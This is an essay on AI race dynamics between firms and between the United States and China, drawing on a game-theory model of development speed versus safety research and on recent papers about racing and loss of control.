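Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

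If the risk is low, both firms race, whatever they know about each other. If it is high enough, they can hold back even when each sees the other's progress very late. In between, each firm can restrain the other by threatening to speed up if the other does, but only if each would find out soon enough. A firm that races in secret while its rival moves only as fast as safety research builds up a lead until the rival notices, and keeps that lead after the rival starts to race too.

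Whether firms hold back can depend on how quickly each would notice the other racing in secret, as an example with illustrative values, not taken from Fudenberg and Koh, shows. Safety research moves at half the speed of full-speed development. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by about half and lowers its rival's by about a quarter. Both firms discount future profits at 20 percent a year, and getting ahead of safety research brings roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster each year. Holding back together is then worth about 6.7 times a firm's current yearly profit. If the rival would notice after one year, racing in secret is worth only 5.7 times that profit, so both firms hold back. If the rival would take three years, racing is worth 7.1 times, so restraint collapses. Restraint lasts only if the rival would notice within about two years and four months.

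Shorter delays make restraint possible but do not guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to race, both will race, no matter how well they can observe each other.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR, working inside companies, could shorten the delay by tracking models before release. That may work between Anthropic and OpenAI, since METR is inside both. No evaluator does this between American and Chinese laboratories. Chinese companies that publish their models reveal a good deal about their progress, but Beijing cannot see the stronger models that American companies keep to themselves.

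In this model, a state benefits from knowing whether its rival has recently sped up. It doesn't learn that by building AI, and it may need only a rough idea of how good the rival's models are. It needs regular, trustworthy signs of what the rival is doing, which is an argument for verification.

### Whether the United States and China are in a race

People who think there is a race can point to official American policy. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. In September 2026 the New York Times quoted President Trump as writing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the first country to develop far more capable AI could dominate the others, as some writers argue, slowing down would be reckless for the United States unless China slowed down too.

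Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this story could create the race it describes. They write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a determined American sprint might push it to race. They see a danger that China would win, that war would break out or that humans would lose control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), explains why haste makes loss of control more likely. When capabilities advance faster, researchers have less time to study the systems at each level before the next arrives, so they have done less safety work by the time any given level is reached.

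An accurate estimate would not settle this disagreement, because different facts about China support different conclusions. Its models are only a short time behind, which suggests a close race, but it produces few chips, which suggests a lopsided one. It also has no visible crash programme for AGI, so it may be racing towards a different goal or not racing at all.

American builders are best at measuring the gap between models, and that gap is the most alarming of these facts. The more reassuring evidence, about what China has chosen to do, came mostly from people who read Chinese documents, such as Kyle Chan and Sam Bresnick. If Washington improved only the judgement that comes from building AI, it might become both more accurate and more hurried. This is an inference from a few cases, and alarm can also lead builders to call for slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026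 Dario Amodei called for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of other American AI companies soon supported the idea. They also report that more than 1,300 people signed a letter asking Washington to back an international effort to make the slowdown possible. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front.

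Better information about Chinese laboratories would not slow a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if American companies stopped worrying about China, they would still worry about one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race because each fears that the other will get ahead, and both firms can be in the same country.

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on AI safety both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking China into a race. That advice depends on their judgement that China has not "yet" decided to race. Beijing could decide to race without releasing a better model, and a government that had focused on measuring models might be late to notice.
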